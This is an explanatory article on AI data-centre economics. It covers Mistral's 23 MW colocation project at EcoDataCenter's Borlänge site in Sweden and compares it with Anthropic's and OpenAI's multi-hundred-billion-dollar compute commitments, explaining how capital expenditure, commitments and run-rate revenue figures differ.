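# Mistral's €1.2 billion Swedish data centre and the scale of US AI infrastructure spending

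## What do the figures in AI infrastructure announcements measure?

AI infrastructure consists of the data centres, chips and power supplies that companies use to create and run AI models. A company announcing new infrastructure usually gives one large sum, which may be the price of equipment, a year's bill, the total of a multi-year contract, or a target with no contract behind it. It is hard to compare Mistral's €1.2 billion project in Sweden with the hundreds of billions of dollars that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised for computing power without knowing which of these each figure represents.

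Former researchers at Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral AI, a Paris company, in 2023 (Glover, *Mistral AI*). It makes an assistant called Le Chat and sells commercial models, but Staley, in *What is Mistral AI?*, credits its rise to open-weight models. Anyone can download such a model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) and run it on their own machines. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told Fortune (2025) that this gives customers better control of their data than American rivals offer. More than 100 large companies buy from Mistral, according to PYMNTS's *Mistral Pushes EU AI Freedom as Revenues Top $400 Million*.

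Ostrovsky estimates in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that ChatGPT, made by the San Francisco company OpenAI, had roughly 1 billion weekly users in June 2026. Wheatley (2026) reported in *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork* that the company filed for a stock market listing that month. A confidential filing keeps the accounts out of public view for a time, so many of OpenAI's figures come from its own announcements and from press reports of investor presentations.

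Anthropic, also based in San Francisco, makes the Claude models and sells mainly to businesses. It is the best documented of the three companies because it has published a prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US law requires before a listing. The prospectus describes Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. The company raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

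### What a data centre contains

SemiAnalysis, a research firm, defines a data centre as a building designed to deliver power to computing equipment. In an AI data centre, most of that equipment is graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Operators stack them in metal cabinets called racks. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes a standard Nvidia rack as a little over two metres tall, with 72 GPUs that together draw more than 100 kilowatts. A rack in an ordinary data centre draws about 10 kilowatts. Fans cannot carry away the heat from an AI rack, so a liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, which releases it outdoors. The International Energy Agency's *Energy demand from AI* explains that switches connect the machines, and that batteries and generators supply electricity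 during power cuts.

Computing equipment costs the most. Fortune (2026) put the price of a single GPU at $25,000 to $40,000, and Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, attributes around 80% of a data centre's cost to GPUs and other gear. Other estimates of the equipment share are lower. The manufacturer Foxconn expects a one-gigawatt site with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips to cost up to $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Its 3,557 racks, at about $9.1 million each, would cost $32 billion, or 69% of the total. The research firm Bernstein assigns close to a third of spending to mechanical and electrical systems such as generators and transformers, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. These estimates cover different generations of chips and may divide costs between building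 and equipment differently.

Electricity costs much less than equipment. In a separate cost model, Epoch AI estimates that owning and running a one-gigawatt site in the United States costs $8.5 billion a year. Its assumptions about power prices and usage imply an electricity bill of about $0.6 billion. Most of the rest is the purchase price of equipment, spread over its useful life. Epoch AI calculates the yearly cost by multiplying the price by a factor that reflects both the item's lifespan and the cost of the money tied up in it. The factor is 0.24 for servers and networks and 0.13 for buildings, so $100 million of servers costs $24 million a year. The estimate for the whole site depends heavily on the lifespan of the computing equipment, rising to about $13 billion a year if the equipment lasts only three years and falling to $7 billion if it lasts seven.

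### Why companies state size in megawatts

A megawatt (MW) is 1,000 kilowatts of electrical power, and a gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW. One megawatt can power fewer than ten of the Nvidia racks described above. Companies state a site's size in megawatts because the power supply limits how many chips it can run and stays in place when the owner replaces them. According to the IEA, traditional data centres use 10 to 25 MW, while large AI sites can use more than 100 MW, which is as much as 100,000 households use. A 1 GW site uses enough electricity to power a city the size of San Diego, according to Epoch AI.

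It is often unclear from announcements whether a figure such as 100 MW is the power for the computers alone or for the whole site. In Epoch AI's survey of 99 AI data centres, the whole site needs 20–50% more power than the computers, so a 100 MW grid connection would leave 67 to 83 MW for computing. Megawatts are also a poor measure of computing output, because newer chips do more calculations with the same power.

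A site complete with chips costs roughly $32 million to $47 million per megawatt. This range comes from Foxconn's figure and from Epoch AI's estimate of $32 billion for construction and equipment at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, which is about 1 GW. If an announced price is far below this range, the most likely explanation is that it leaves out some or all of the chips.

### Training and inference

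Training teaches a model patterns from vast amounts of data. Developers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. Inference means running the finished model to answer a user. Ostrovsky estimates that training a recent leading model takes about 10²⁶ operations and generating one response takes about 10¹⁴, so training takes about as much arithmetic as generating a trillion responses.

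The compute needed for inference grows with the number of customers and what they ask for. Developers train a model before it earns anything, and Ostrovsky reports that they use many times as much compute on experiments and abandoned models as on the final training run. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). A developer can therefore need far more capacity than its current customers use.

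### Owning, colocation and renting

An AI developer that owns a data centre outright pays for the building and chips with its own cash or borrowed money, and it bears the loss on any idle capacity.

In colocation, one company builds and runs the data centre, and another rents space and power in it for its own machines. The landlord borrows to build, and lenders rely on the tenant's lease as assurance that rent will come in. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, compares this to a shop chain signing a 20-year lease before the mall exists, and the developer using that lease to get a bank loan. The tenant must pay for the chips, which are usually the larger expense. If the chips sit idle, the tenant still owes rent while its hardware loses value.

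When an AI developer rents cloud capacity, the cloud company owns and finances the building and the chips. The contract determines who bears the loss on idle machines. If the developer pays by the hour, it can stop renting and leave the cloud company with the loss. Large AI developers, however, usually reserve capacity years ahead. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that Anthropic owes much of its cloud spending regardless of how much its customers use.

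| Arrangement | Who buys the chips | Who finances the building | Who bears the loss on idle capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning | AI developer | AI developer | AI developer |
| Colocation | AI developer | Landlord | AI developer, until the lease ends |
| Cloud, paid by use | Cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company |
| Cloud, reserved for years | Cloud company | Cloud company | AI developer, until the contract ends |

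The last column is accurate only while the developer can pay. If the developer fails, the landlord or cloud company and their lenders bear the loss.

Real projects mix these arrangements. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes a scheme called Anthropic Direct, in which partners secure the land, power and building and run the site, while Anthropic leases the computing equipment. Data Center Dynamics reported that at Abilene, Oracle leases the site from the developer Crusoe, and that the computing is for OpenAI. Crusoe's construction cost, Oracle's lease and OpenAI's contract with Oracle can each appear in an announcement, so adding them up counts much of the same money more than once.

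### Four kinds of spending figure

Capital expenditure is money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips. It appears in the buyer's accounts, and in AI the buyers are mostly big technology companies. Five of them together spent more than $400 billion in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Anthropic, which rents nearly everything, spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026.

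Compute expense is the cost of the computing a company used over a period, including rent. Anthropic's was $8.9 billion in those same six months, 18 times its capital expenditure. Capital expenditure alone therefore greatly understates the scale of Anthropic's computing, which is among the largest in the world.

A compute commitment is a contract to buy or lease capacity in future years. Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, came to $900.9 billion in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Only $70.7 billion, or about 8%, fell due in the 12 months after 30 September. Some contracts are non-cancellable, so the buyer must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. Tully found that such terms covered 70% of the $630 billion in contracts he examined in the original prospectus.

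A stated ambition does not oblige a company to spend the money. In January 2025 OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) introduced a new company that "intends to invest $500 billion over the next four years". OpenAI later called the same $500 billion a "commitment" when it announced a partnership with Oracle, but the change of wording did not create a contract. Ambitions can also change quickly. In February 2026 OpenAI gave investors a compute target of about $600 billion to 2030, and a presentation in July put the figure at $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Part of the increase may come from a broader definition, since the July figure covers infrastructure as well as compute.

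### Three measures of sales

Companies' revenue figures are not calculated consistently either. A run rate, or annualised revenue, scales a recent period's sales up to a year. Mistral's figure of just over $400 million in February 2026 was the previous month's sales multiplied by 12, according to PYMNTS. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and a month of subscriptions by 12, then adds the results, according to Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, quoted by Willison (2026).

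Annual recurring revenue (ARR) originally meant the yearly value of continuing contracts and subscriptions, but many AI customers pay by usage, and the term is now applied more loosely. OnlyCFO's *The "ARR" Guide for an AI World* suggests reading it in 2026 as "annual run-rate revenue". A Stanford professor points out in PYMNTS's *AI Firms' Annual Recurring Revenue Metrics Draw Scrutiny* that no US regulator defines ARR and no auditor has to check it. Companies therefore dispute each other's figures. OpenAI's chief revenue officer, for example, accused Anthropic of inflating its figure through the way it counts sales made via Amazon and Google, according to Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds*.

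Under accounting rules, a company recognises revenue as it delivers the service, so a one-year contract for $120,000 adds $10,000 a month. A fast-growing company's recognised revenue is far below its run rate. Anthropic's run rate passed $47 billion in May 2026, according to an announcement quoted by Willison (2026), but its recognised revenue for the first half of the year was $16.3 billion.

### An invented example

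Suppose a company's monthly sales of AI services rose in equal steps from $1 million in January to $10 million in December. Its annual run rate is now $120 million, although it sold only $66 million over the year. It then signs a five-year lease on computing capacity for $600 million, payable in equal instalments.

The lease costs $120 million a year, the same as the company's annual revenue run rate. That ratio of one is alarming because it leaves nothing for salaries or other expenses, and it rises to 1.8 when measured against actual sales of $66 million. A headline might divide the full $600 million commitment by $120 million and report that the company has committed five times its revenue, but that compares five years of cost with one year of sales.

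December's sales are also not enough to determine whether the company can afford the lease. Suppose the capacity opens a year later. Rent would be half of monthly sales if they had doubled to $20 million by then, but twice monthly sales if they had fallen to $5 million. The $600 million total matters most in the second case, because under a non-cancellable lease the company owes all of it regardless of sales.

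The company could also have bought servers for $500 million. Multiplying that price by Epoch AI's factor of 0.24 gives the same annual cost of $120 million, excluding the building and electricity. The company would then have announced $500 million of capital expenditure instead of a $600 million commitment, for much the same machines.

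## What did Mistral commit to in Sweden?

On 11 February 2026, Mistral and EcoDataCenter, a Swedish company that builds and runs data centres, announced "a strategic, long-term investment of €1.2 billion" (about $1.42 billion) at EcoDataCenter's site in Borlänge, central Sweden. According to their joint press release (EcoDataCenter, 2026), the facility will open in 2027 and house Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, the generation that Foxconn priced at $47 billion per gigawatt. It is Mistral's first AI infrastructure outside France, and the company plans to develop and run its next models there.

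The press release doesn't give the facility's size. Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, told a technology conference in Sweden the same day that it was a 23 MW facility that "can actually serve a lot of enterprises", according to Tech.eu's *Mistral boss calls for European unity in AI race* (2026). According to *EcoDataCenter*, a page in the industry directory Baxtel, the first two buildings at Borlänge will have 24 MW of IT capacity, meaning power for the computers alone, and Mistral has leased 23 MW of it.

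EcoDataCenter advertises 250 MW for the whole campus at launch and up to 600 MW later. Mistral's share is therefore less than a tenth of the launch capacity. It is also about a ninth of the 200 MW that NVIDIA says Mistral aims to have across Europe by 2027.

### Who builds, who rents and who pays

EcoDataCenter will design, build and operate the site, and Mistral will install its computing equipment there under a colocation arrangement. BeBeez's *French AI firm Mistral signs $1.2bn deal to build EcoDataCenter facility* (2026), which reproduces a Data Center Dynamics report, describes a lease, and Baxtel lists EcoDataCenter as the building's owner. Mistral will therefore have to pay rent and also finance the chips. Some press coverage suggests outright ownership. Tech.eu reported that Mistral had committed the money to build data centres, and The Decoder described an investment in Mistral's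 "own data centers".

EcoDataCenter, the landlord, dates from 2014 or 2015. The Nordic property investor Areim took a majority stake in 2018 for around SEK 200 million ($22 million). EcoDataCenter's main site is in Falun, about 20 km from Borlänge. ByggPartner has built five solid-timber data halls for the company since 2017, with about 35,000 square metres of floor space in total, according to ByggPartnerGruppen's *Nytt prestigefullt samverkansuppdrag till ByggPartner* (2025). In April 2025 EcoDataCenter sold three other Swedish facilities to focus on very large customers.

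The two companies have not disclosed how the €1.2 billion divides between rent and chips, how long the lease runs, whether Mistral can cancel it, or who will lend the money for the equipment. For Mistral's site near Paris, the law firm Linklaters named seven banks behind an $830 million loan for Nvidia chips. The length of the Swedish lease matters a great deal because Mistral's run rate is just over $400 million. A ten-year lease that it can't cancel could leave Mistral paying rent long after its Vera Rubin chips are obsolete. A five-year lease would let it leave or renegotiate at about the time it needed new chips.

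It is unclear who is investing the €1.2 billion. The press release and Nordic Defence Sector's *Mistral AI builds data center in Borlänge* describe a joint investment, whereas Tech.eu attributes the whole sum to Mistral. If the figure includes EcoDataCenter's spending on the buildings, Mistral will spend less than €1.2 billion on equipment, but it will also owe rent that the figure leaves out.

The companies promise "a fully European AI stack", with data stored and processed in Europe. Mistral's models and its landlord, EcoDataCenter, are European, but Nvidia, which designs the chips, is American. One of the customers may be American too. In July 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced an expanded partnership with Mistral, and Baxtel reports that Microsoft agreed to rent AI computing capacity from Mistral's data centres in France and Sweden. Microsoft's payments would then cover part of the cost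 of the Swedish site.

### How much capacity €1.2 billion should buy

If the €1.2 billion ($1.42 billion) pays for a complete site with chips, it would buy about 24 to 37 MW of capacity. The higher figure assumes a cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, which is within the range of estimates for a fully equipped site. The lower figure is based on a planned 200 MW site in Finland priced at €10 billion.

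| Yardstick | Cost per megawatt | Capacity for $1.42 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for Abilene, Texas | $32 million | 44 MW |
| $38 billion per gigawatt | $38 million | 37 MW |
| Foxconn's estimate for Vera Rubin chips | $47 million | 30 MW |
| Planned site in Finland | $59 million (€50 million) | 24 MW |
| Borlänge, as announced | $62 million (€52 million) | 23 MW |

Much of Borlänge's higher cost per megawatt in this comparison probably comes from how the sources count megawatts. Baxtel's figure of 23 MW covers only the computers, while the gigawatt in estimates such as Foxconn's appears to cover the whole site, including cooling and losses. Adding the 20–50% of extra power that Epoch AI's survey found gives a site of 28 to 35 MW. On that basis, Mistral's project costs $41 million to $51 million per megawatt, a range that includes Foxconn's $47 million.

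Other differences are harder to quantify. Abilene uses an earlier generation of Nvidia chips, which cost less per megawatt. A company ordering chips for 23 MW has less bargaining power than one ordering for a gigawatt. Some announced sums include years of rent, electricity and maintenance, while others cover only construction and equipment.

Foxconn's figures also allow a rough guess at what the €1.2 billion ($1.42 billion) covers. Scaling its one-gigawatt site down to 28 to 35 MW gives roughly 100 to 120 racks, which would cost $0.9 billion to $1.1 billion. That would leave $0.3 billion to $0.5 billion.

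The remainder could equally pay for building the data centre, including its power and cooling systems, or for renting it. Foxconn's estimate implies a construction cost of $0.4 billion to $0.5 billion, which is about the size of the remainder. Epoch AI's factor of 0.13 for buildings converts that cost to $54 million to $67 million a year, so the remainder would cover between four and a half and ten years of rent.

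The €1.2 billion is much harder to explain if it excludes the chips. ByggPartner valued one new hall at Falun at about SEK 650 million (ByggPartnerGruppen, *ByggPartner slår följe med EcoDataCenter på tillväxtresa*, 2025) and another at SEK 300 million. Installation contracts for individual buildings at Borlänge range from about SEK 100 million to the SEK 650 million that Bravida (2026), a Nordic installation company, announced in July. Two buildings at these prices would cost between €75 million and €245 million, at most about a fifth of the total. The halls may differ in size from Mistral's, and the contracts may leave out items such as backup generators, but these differences are unlikely to account for the other four fifths.

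### Why Mistral chose Sweden

Mensch said Mistral chose Sweden for its low-carbon electricity. He told the conference that Mistral works with many European companies and that "sustainability is a big concern for us". Sweden generates almost all its electricity from hydropower, nuclear reactors and wind. France, Mistral's home country, also has low-carbon electricity, thanks to its reactors, so this reason better explains why Mistral preferred Sweden to most of Europe than why it looked outside France.

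Mistral chose Borlänge, which is in the same electricity price zone as Stockholm, rather than the north, where Swedish power is usually cheapest. Sweden has had four price zones since 2011, and newer industries that use a lot of power, including data centres, have increasingly settled in the cheaper ones. Cheap electricity is therefore a weak explanation for Mistral's decision, though it is a common reason for building in Sweden.

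The possible savings are also small. Computers drawing 23 MW around the clock use about 200,000 megawatt-hours a year. If electricity cost €10 less per megawatt-hour than elsewhere, Mistral would save about €2 million a year. If it cost €50 less, Mistral would save about €10 million a year, less than 1% of the announced investment.

Access to the grid probably matters more than a low price. In EQT's *AI has an energy problem*, Elisabeth Cremona, an analyst at the energy research group Ember, calls grid availability the biggest factor in where large companies place data centres, "above price or anything". The article describes waits of up to 13 years for a connection in some major markets and pauses on new projects in Dublin and Amsterdam, while the Nordic grids are among the least congested in Europe. EQT, a Swedish investment firm with holdings in data centres, has an interest in presenting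 the region well, but its account fits what happened at Borlänge.

EcoDataCenter is building on the site of the former Kvarnsveden paper mill. Paper mills need a lot of electricity, which probably helps explain why so much power is available there. The battery maker Northvolt had planned a factory on the site but withdrew, according to ITPro's *Sweden's biggest data center planned for 2027*. The municipality bought the property in 2024 and sold about 20 hectares of it to EcoDataCenter that year for SEK 400 million ($39 million). If the first buildings open on schedule, they will be running about three years after EcoDataCenter bought the land.

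Sweden's cool climate also helps, because cold air and water can remove heat that would require refrigeration at a warmer site. RISE, a Swedish research institute, reports that an experimental data centre at Boden, in the far north, used only 1.5% more power than its computers did. At that rate, the overhead for Mistral's 23 MW would be about 0.3 MW, compared with 5 to 12 MW at the rates in Epoch AI's survey. Borlänge is much further south, and a commercial site is unlikely to match a research project's record.

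Newer chips also reduce the advantage of cold weather. According to Capacity, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in January 2026 that fairly warm water can cool the company's Rubin chips, so operators do not need water chillers. Sites in warmer countries would then save much of the same electricity.

Mistral's choice of EcoDataCenter as landlord may have mattered as much as its choice of Sweden. EcoDataCenter's earlier customers include the carmaker BMW, the translation company DeepL and CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI computing and already supplies Mistral. In June 2024 the Nordic Investment Bank lent EcoDataCenter SEK 280 million towards a 24 MW expansion at Falun (NIB, *EcoDC AB*, 2024). The first two buildings at Borlänge will together also have a capacity of 24 MW, so EcoDataCenter has taken on a project of this size before.

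Falun's environmental record also fits the concern Mensch described. EconoTimes' *Sweden’s Falun Data Center Reuses Computing Heat for District Heating*, citing The Guardian, describes an 80 MW site with a fully renewable power supply, where AI accounts for 70% of the computing. Its waste heat dries wood pellets and warms homes in the town. EcoDataCenter invested about SEK 50 million, a small sum by the standards of AI infrastructure, to complete the 80 MW supply in a joint project with two energy companies.

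When EcoDataCenter bought the Borlänge land, its chief executive, Peter Michelson, argued that the company could use the same local partners there and connect the two sites into very large computing clusters. With only 23 MW, Mistral has little immediate use for such a link, but it could become useful if Mistral rents more space.

Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, told the same conference that the country's "political stability" gives investors an advantage over the United States, where policy can change with a tweet. She was promoting Sweden, but the argument suits a company whose customers want to depend less on American suppliers.

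### Progress by late 2026

EcoDataCenter was already building the data centre before Mistral signed. In early 2025 it applied for an environmental permit to build and run the data centre and its backup generators. The court granted the permit, and EcoDataCenter broke ground on 24 September 2025, almost five months before the two companies announced their deal.

In its February press release, Mistral promised to open the data centre in 2027, without being more specific. When construction began, EcoDataCenter (2025) expected to complete the first data centre in early 2027. In April 2026, however, Bravida won contracts worth about SEK 200 million for electrical work in two buildings at Borlänge, apparently the two that Mistral will use, and it expects to finish in mid-2027. Mistral cannot run its racks without power, so it is more likely to open in the second half of the year than the first.

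The local utility, Borlänge Energi, is building two substations next to the server halls to reduce the voltage from 145,000 to 10,000 volts. The substations will draw power from a station at Kvarnsveden owned by the grid company Ellevio. Mistral AI's page *The frontier AI cloud* lists the Swedish site as "in motion" from February 2026.

The campus's planned capacity has grown, while Mistral's share has stayed at 23 MW. In 2024 EcoDataCenter planned at least 240 MW, and Borlänge Energi spoke of up to 360 MW, according to DatacenterDynamics' *EcoDataCenter plans 240MW campus in Borlänge, Sweden*. A year later the upper figure was 600 MW, and EcoDataCenter had agreed to buy about 20 more hectares for SEK 200 million. Baxtel expects up to nine buildings over eight to ten years.

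Work on the third building began in July 2026, when Bravida took on its electricity, lighting and cooling systems. It should be complete in the first quarter of 2028. The contract is worth more than six times as much as the April work on either of the first two buildings, which suggests that the third is much larger, although the cooling systems account for some of the difference. EcoDataCenter and Bravida aimed to recruit around 150 electricians, pipe fitters and engineers for the site during the autumn. These are construction jobs, so they give little indication of how many people the finished site will employ.

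EcoDataCenter has raised SEK 20 billion over three years, which it gives as approximately €1.8 billion. This includes SEK 6.7 billion (about €600 million) of debt from Deutsche Bank, which Areim announced after raising SEK 5 billion from institutional investors earlier that year. In BTW Media's *EcoDataCenter expands AI data and cloud growth in Sweden*, Michelson estimates that the new debt will last about two years. EcoDataCenter will therefore have to return to lenders long before it fills the campus, and a tenant's lease is the main thing it can show them. If Mistral struggled to pay, EcoDataCenter would lose nearly all the rent from its first two buildings.

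By August 2026, EcoDataCenter had secured land for a third campus, at Smedjebacken in the same region, and it hopes to start construction in 2027 if it obtains the permits, according to w.media's *EcoDataCenter secures land for third Swedish data center campus*.

Local politicians have supported the Borlänge project. EcoDataCenter reported in 2024 that the municipality's political majority backed the land sale, which still needed a council vote. When construction began, municipal board chairman Erik Nises welcomed the return of industry to the mill. Residents could formally object during the permit process. In its *Kungörelse* (2025), Nacka tingsrätt, the court handling the application, invited written comments until 4 April 2025 and warned that it might decide without a hearing.

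Euro.cz's *Vypadá jako IKEA, ale IKEA to není*, a feature on the Falun site, notes that the usual complaints against data centres concern electricity, water and land. EcoDataCenter addresses the complaint about land well at Borlänge, where it is reusing an industrial site. It addresses the one about electricity with renewable supply and, at Falun, by reusing waste heat. Water has been more difficult. Länsstyrelsen Dalarna, the county authority, ordered the company in *Beslut om slutliga villkor för EcoDataCenter i Dalarna AB* to stop cooling its Falun site with municipal drinking water as soon as it has the permits to use another source.

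## How much have OpenAI and Anthropic committed to computing, and where does the money come from?

Mistral's Swedish project is worth about $1.42 billion. By November 2026 Anthropic had signed contracts worth $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, which is more than 600 times as much. OpenAI told investors in July that it planned to spend $856 billion. Anthropic had to describe its contracts to investors before it could list its shares, whereas OpenAI's figure is a plan, and only some of the contracts behind it are public.

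### When Anthropic has to pay

Anthropic left the total blank in the prospectus it published on 26 October 2026. A week later it filled in the figure as $895.4 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The current total comes from Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 10 November.

According to EconoTimes's summary of the amendment, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, and Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all of the remaining $449 billion falls between 2031 and 2045. If the $451.6 billion includes the first year's payments, Anthropic will owe an average of about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030, and about $30 billion a year after that.

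Some of Anthropic's payments will continue for many years because some contracts for power and buildings last much longer than those for chips. Its leases on equipment from the chip company Broadcom run for five years, while some of its power and data centre agreements run for 20, with yearly price increases, according to Global Data Center Hub. Some of the planned sites will generate their own electricity from natural gas, and Anthropic will pay for the fuel at whatever price. Developers need a customer to commit for decades before they can finance a gas plant, so Anthropic has agreed to pay for power long after its first chips are obsolete.

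Anthropic's actual spending is much smaller but is rising quickly. Its compute and infrastructure expense was $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, including $5.6 billion in the second quarter. It rose to $9.9 billion in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The $70.7 billion due over the following year is four times the annual rate of the first half and 1.8 times that of the third quarter. These ratios are approximate because payments and accounting expenses don't always fall in the same period.

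Short-term contracts made up $5.0 billion of the third-quarter expense. Anthropic told investors that this capacity costs significantly more than capacity it reserves for several years. The short-term capacity likely comes from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which now also rents out AI computing. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that SpaceX received $5.03 billion that quarter from a buyer SpaceX calls "Customer B", which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic.

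### Anthropic's suppliers

Anthropic owes each of the three big cloud companies, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, a minimum payment regardless of how much capacity it uses. The minimums total $276.2 billion, or about $34 billion a year if Anthropic spreads each evenly over its contract, by Sean's arithmetic.

SpaceX's AI subsidiary, SpaceXAI, could soon receive more each year than those three together. Anthropic's rent will reach about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. Anthropic could pay at most $120.5 billion under the agreements, according to Zinner (2026) in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, but either company can end them at short notice from early 2027.

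| Supplier or contract | Amount | Period | What the figure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google cloud | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Minimum |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Minimum |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Minimum |
| SpaceXAI | $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Upper limit |
| Chips leased for Anthropic's dedicated sites | $125.2 billion | Five years | Rent, excluding interest |
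| Nscale and Lambda | $86 billion | Not stated | Upper limit |
| Akamai | $11.6 billion | Seven years | Approximate commitment |
| Further capacity on Google's chips | $125–150 billion | 2028 to 2031 | Estimate, outside the table of obligations |

The figure for leased chips comes from Forlini. The combined figure for Nscale and Lambda, smaller companies that rent out AI computing, comes from a draft of the prospectus that Parekh (2026) described in *AI* five days before publication. Akamai, a long-established internet company, disclosed its contract in its own filings, according to Cape Fear Advisors (2026) in *Adding it Up*, but Anthropic's prospectus doesn't name the company.

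Excluding the last row, these amounts add up to about $620 billion, which leaves roughly $280 billion of the $900.9 billion unexplained. The long agreements for power and buildings probably account for much of the gap, and further chip leases may also contribute. Parekh's draft put Anthropic's Broadcom chip contracts at more than $160 billion, compared with $125.2 billion in the table.

### Why published totals differ

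Five news reports and newsletters published within four weeks gave six different totals for Anthropic, between $390 billion and $901 billion. Most drew on the same prospectus or a draft of it.

| Total | Who gave it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $389.9 billion | Kahn | Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceXAI |
| $475 billion | Kahn | Major cloud suppliers, including Nscale and Lambda |
| $542–567 billion | Forlini | $417 billion of contracts, plus the estimate for further Google chips |
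| $630 billion | Tully | Seven contracts for cloud services and leased equipment |
| $750 billion | Parekh | Cloud contracts, Broadcom chips and up to $150 billion still in negotiation |
| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes | All purchase and lease obligations |

Leases explain much of the gap between the lower and higher totals. US accounts list leases on buildings and chips separately from purchase commitments, such as reserved cloud capacity. Kahn found that Anthropic's total rose from $475 billion to as much as $750 billion once he counted leases on chips.

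Some totals also mix minimums with maximums. Kahn said Anthropic had pledged "at least" $389.9 billion to four suppliers, but that sum includes $120.5 billion for SpaceXAI, which is the most Anthropic could pay it. The minimums for the other three suppliers came to $269.4 billion at the time.

Other totals include capacity that Anthropic has not yet firmly ordered. Forlini counts the $125 billion to $150 billion for Google's chips, which Anthropic leaves out of its table of obligations because the amount depends on delivery, prices and other conditions. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the official total of $895.4 billion that Anthropic reported on 2 November also included $213.8 billion from arrangements that depended on conditions, such as the supplier finding finance, or that one side could end, leaving about $682 billion without them.

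Anthropic also kept signing contracts while journalists were totalling its commitments. In the first half of 2026, its purchase commitments grew from $54.6 billion to $265.6 billion, and its leases that had yet to start grew from $50.2 billion to $321.4 billion. After June, it took on about $245 billion more in minimum obligations. Its minimum obligation to Google alone rose by $6.8 billion between the October prospectus and its first amendment.

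### Why Anthropic buys so little equipment

Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 because it rents nearly everything, which leaves the capital expenditure to its suppliers. It told investors that its strategy is "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments" (accelerators are AI chips). Data centres and power connections take years to build, and a chip ordered too early may be out of date when the building opens. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, so it can lease a building now and later fill it with whichever chips offer the best value.

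Even so, Anthropic is taking more direct control of its chips through Anthropic Direct, the scheme in which partners run a site for its exclusive use. The first site opened in 2026. One motive is that Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell competing AI products. Forlini reports Anthropic's warning that they could put their own computing needs first or learn about its business from its orders. Anthropic also plans to save money by replacing the expensive short-term capacity it rents when demand is high with cheaper long-term capacity at its dedicated sites.

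Tully describes this as a move to buying chips and expects capital expenditure to grow from its very low level. Anthropic expects capital expenditure "and other commitments" to make up a larger share of its infrastructure investment, but those commitments include leases. Forlini and Global Data Center Hub both describe Anthropic Direct as mainly a way of leasing chips. Anthropic will therefore probably buy more equipment than before but still rent most of what it uses.

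### OpenAI's targets and contracts

OpenAI has not published a schedule of its obligations. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 OpenAI gave investors a target of about $600 billion to 2030, which was much lower partly because it covered a shorter period. The July figure was 43% higher than the February target, perhaps partly because it was defined more broadly.

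OpenAI's largest known contract is with Oracle, an American software and cloud company. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that the contract was worth about $300 billion over roughly five years from 2027. In October, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, over a period that neither company disclosed. Amazon signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with OpenAI in November 2025 and expanded it by $100 billion over eight years in February 2026. In 2025, CoreWeave, which also supplies Mistral, announced contracts with OpenAI worth up to $22.4 billion.

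These contracts total about $710 billion on the terms first announced or reported. The total is not comparable with the $856 billion target because some contracts run beyond 2030, and the companies may have changed the terms since. OpenAI has also agreed to use 6 GW of AMD's chips and 10 GW of chips it is designing with Broadcom. At the prices for complete data centres given earlier, 16 GW would cost more than $500 billion, but the chips may go into sites the other contracts already cover.

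The main evidence for OpenAI's contracts comes from its suppliers' filings, which report their backlog, the value of contracts they have signed but not yet fulfilled. Oracle's backlog jumped from $138 billion to $455 billion in the quarter that ended in August 2025, which fits a single new contract of about $300 billion. Microsoft disclosed in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion commercial backlog, or roughly $280 billion.

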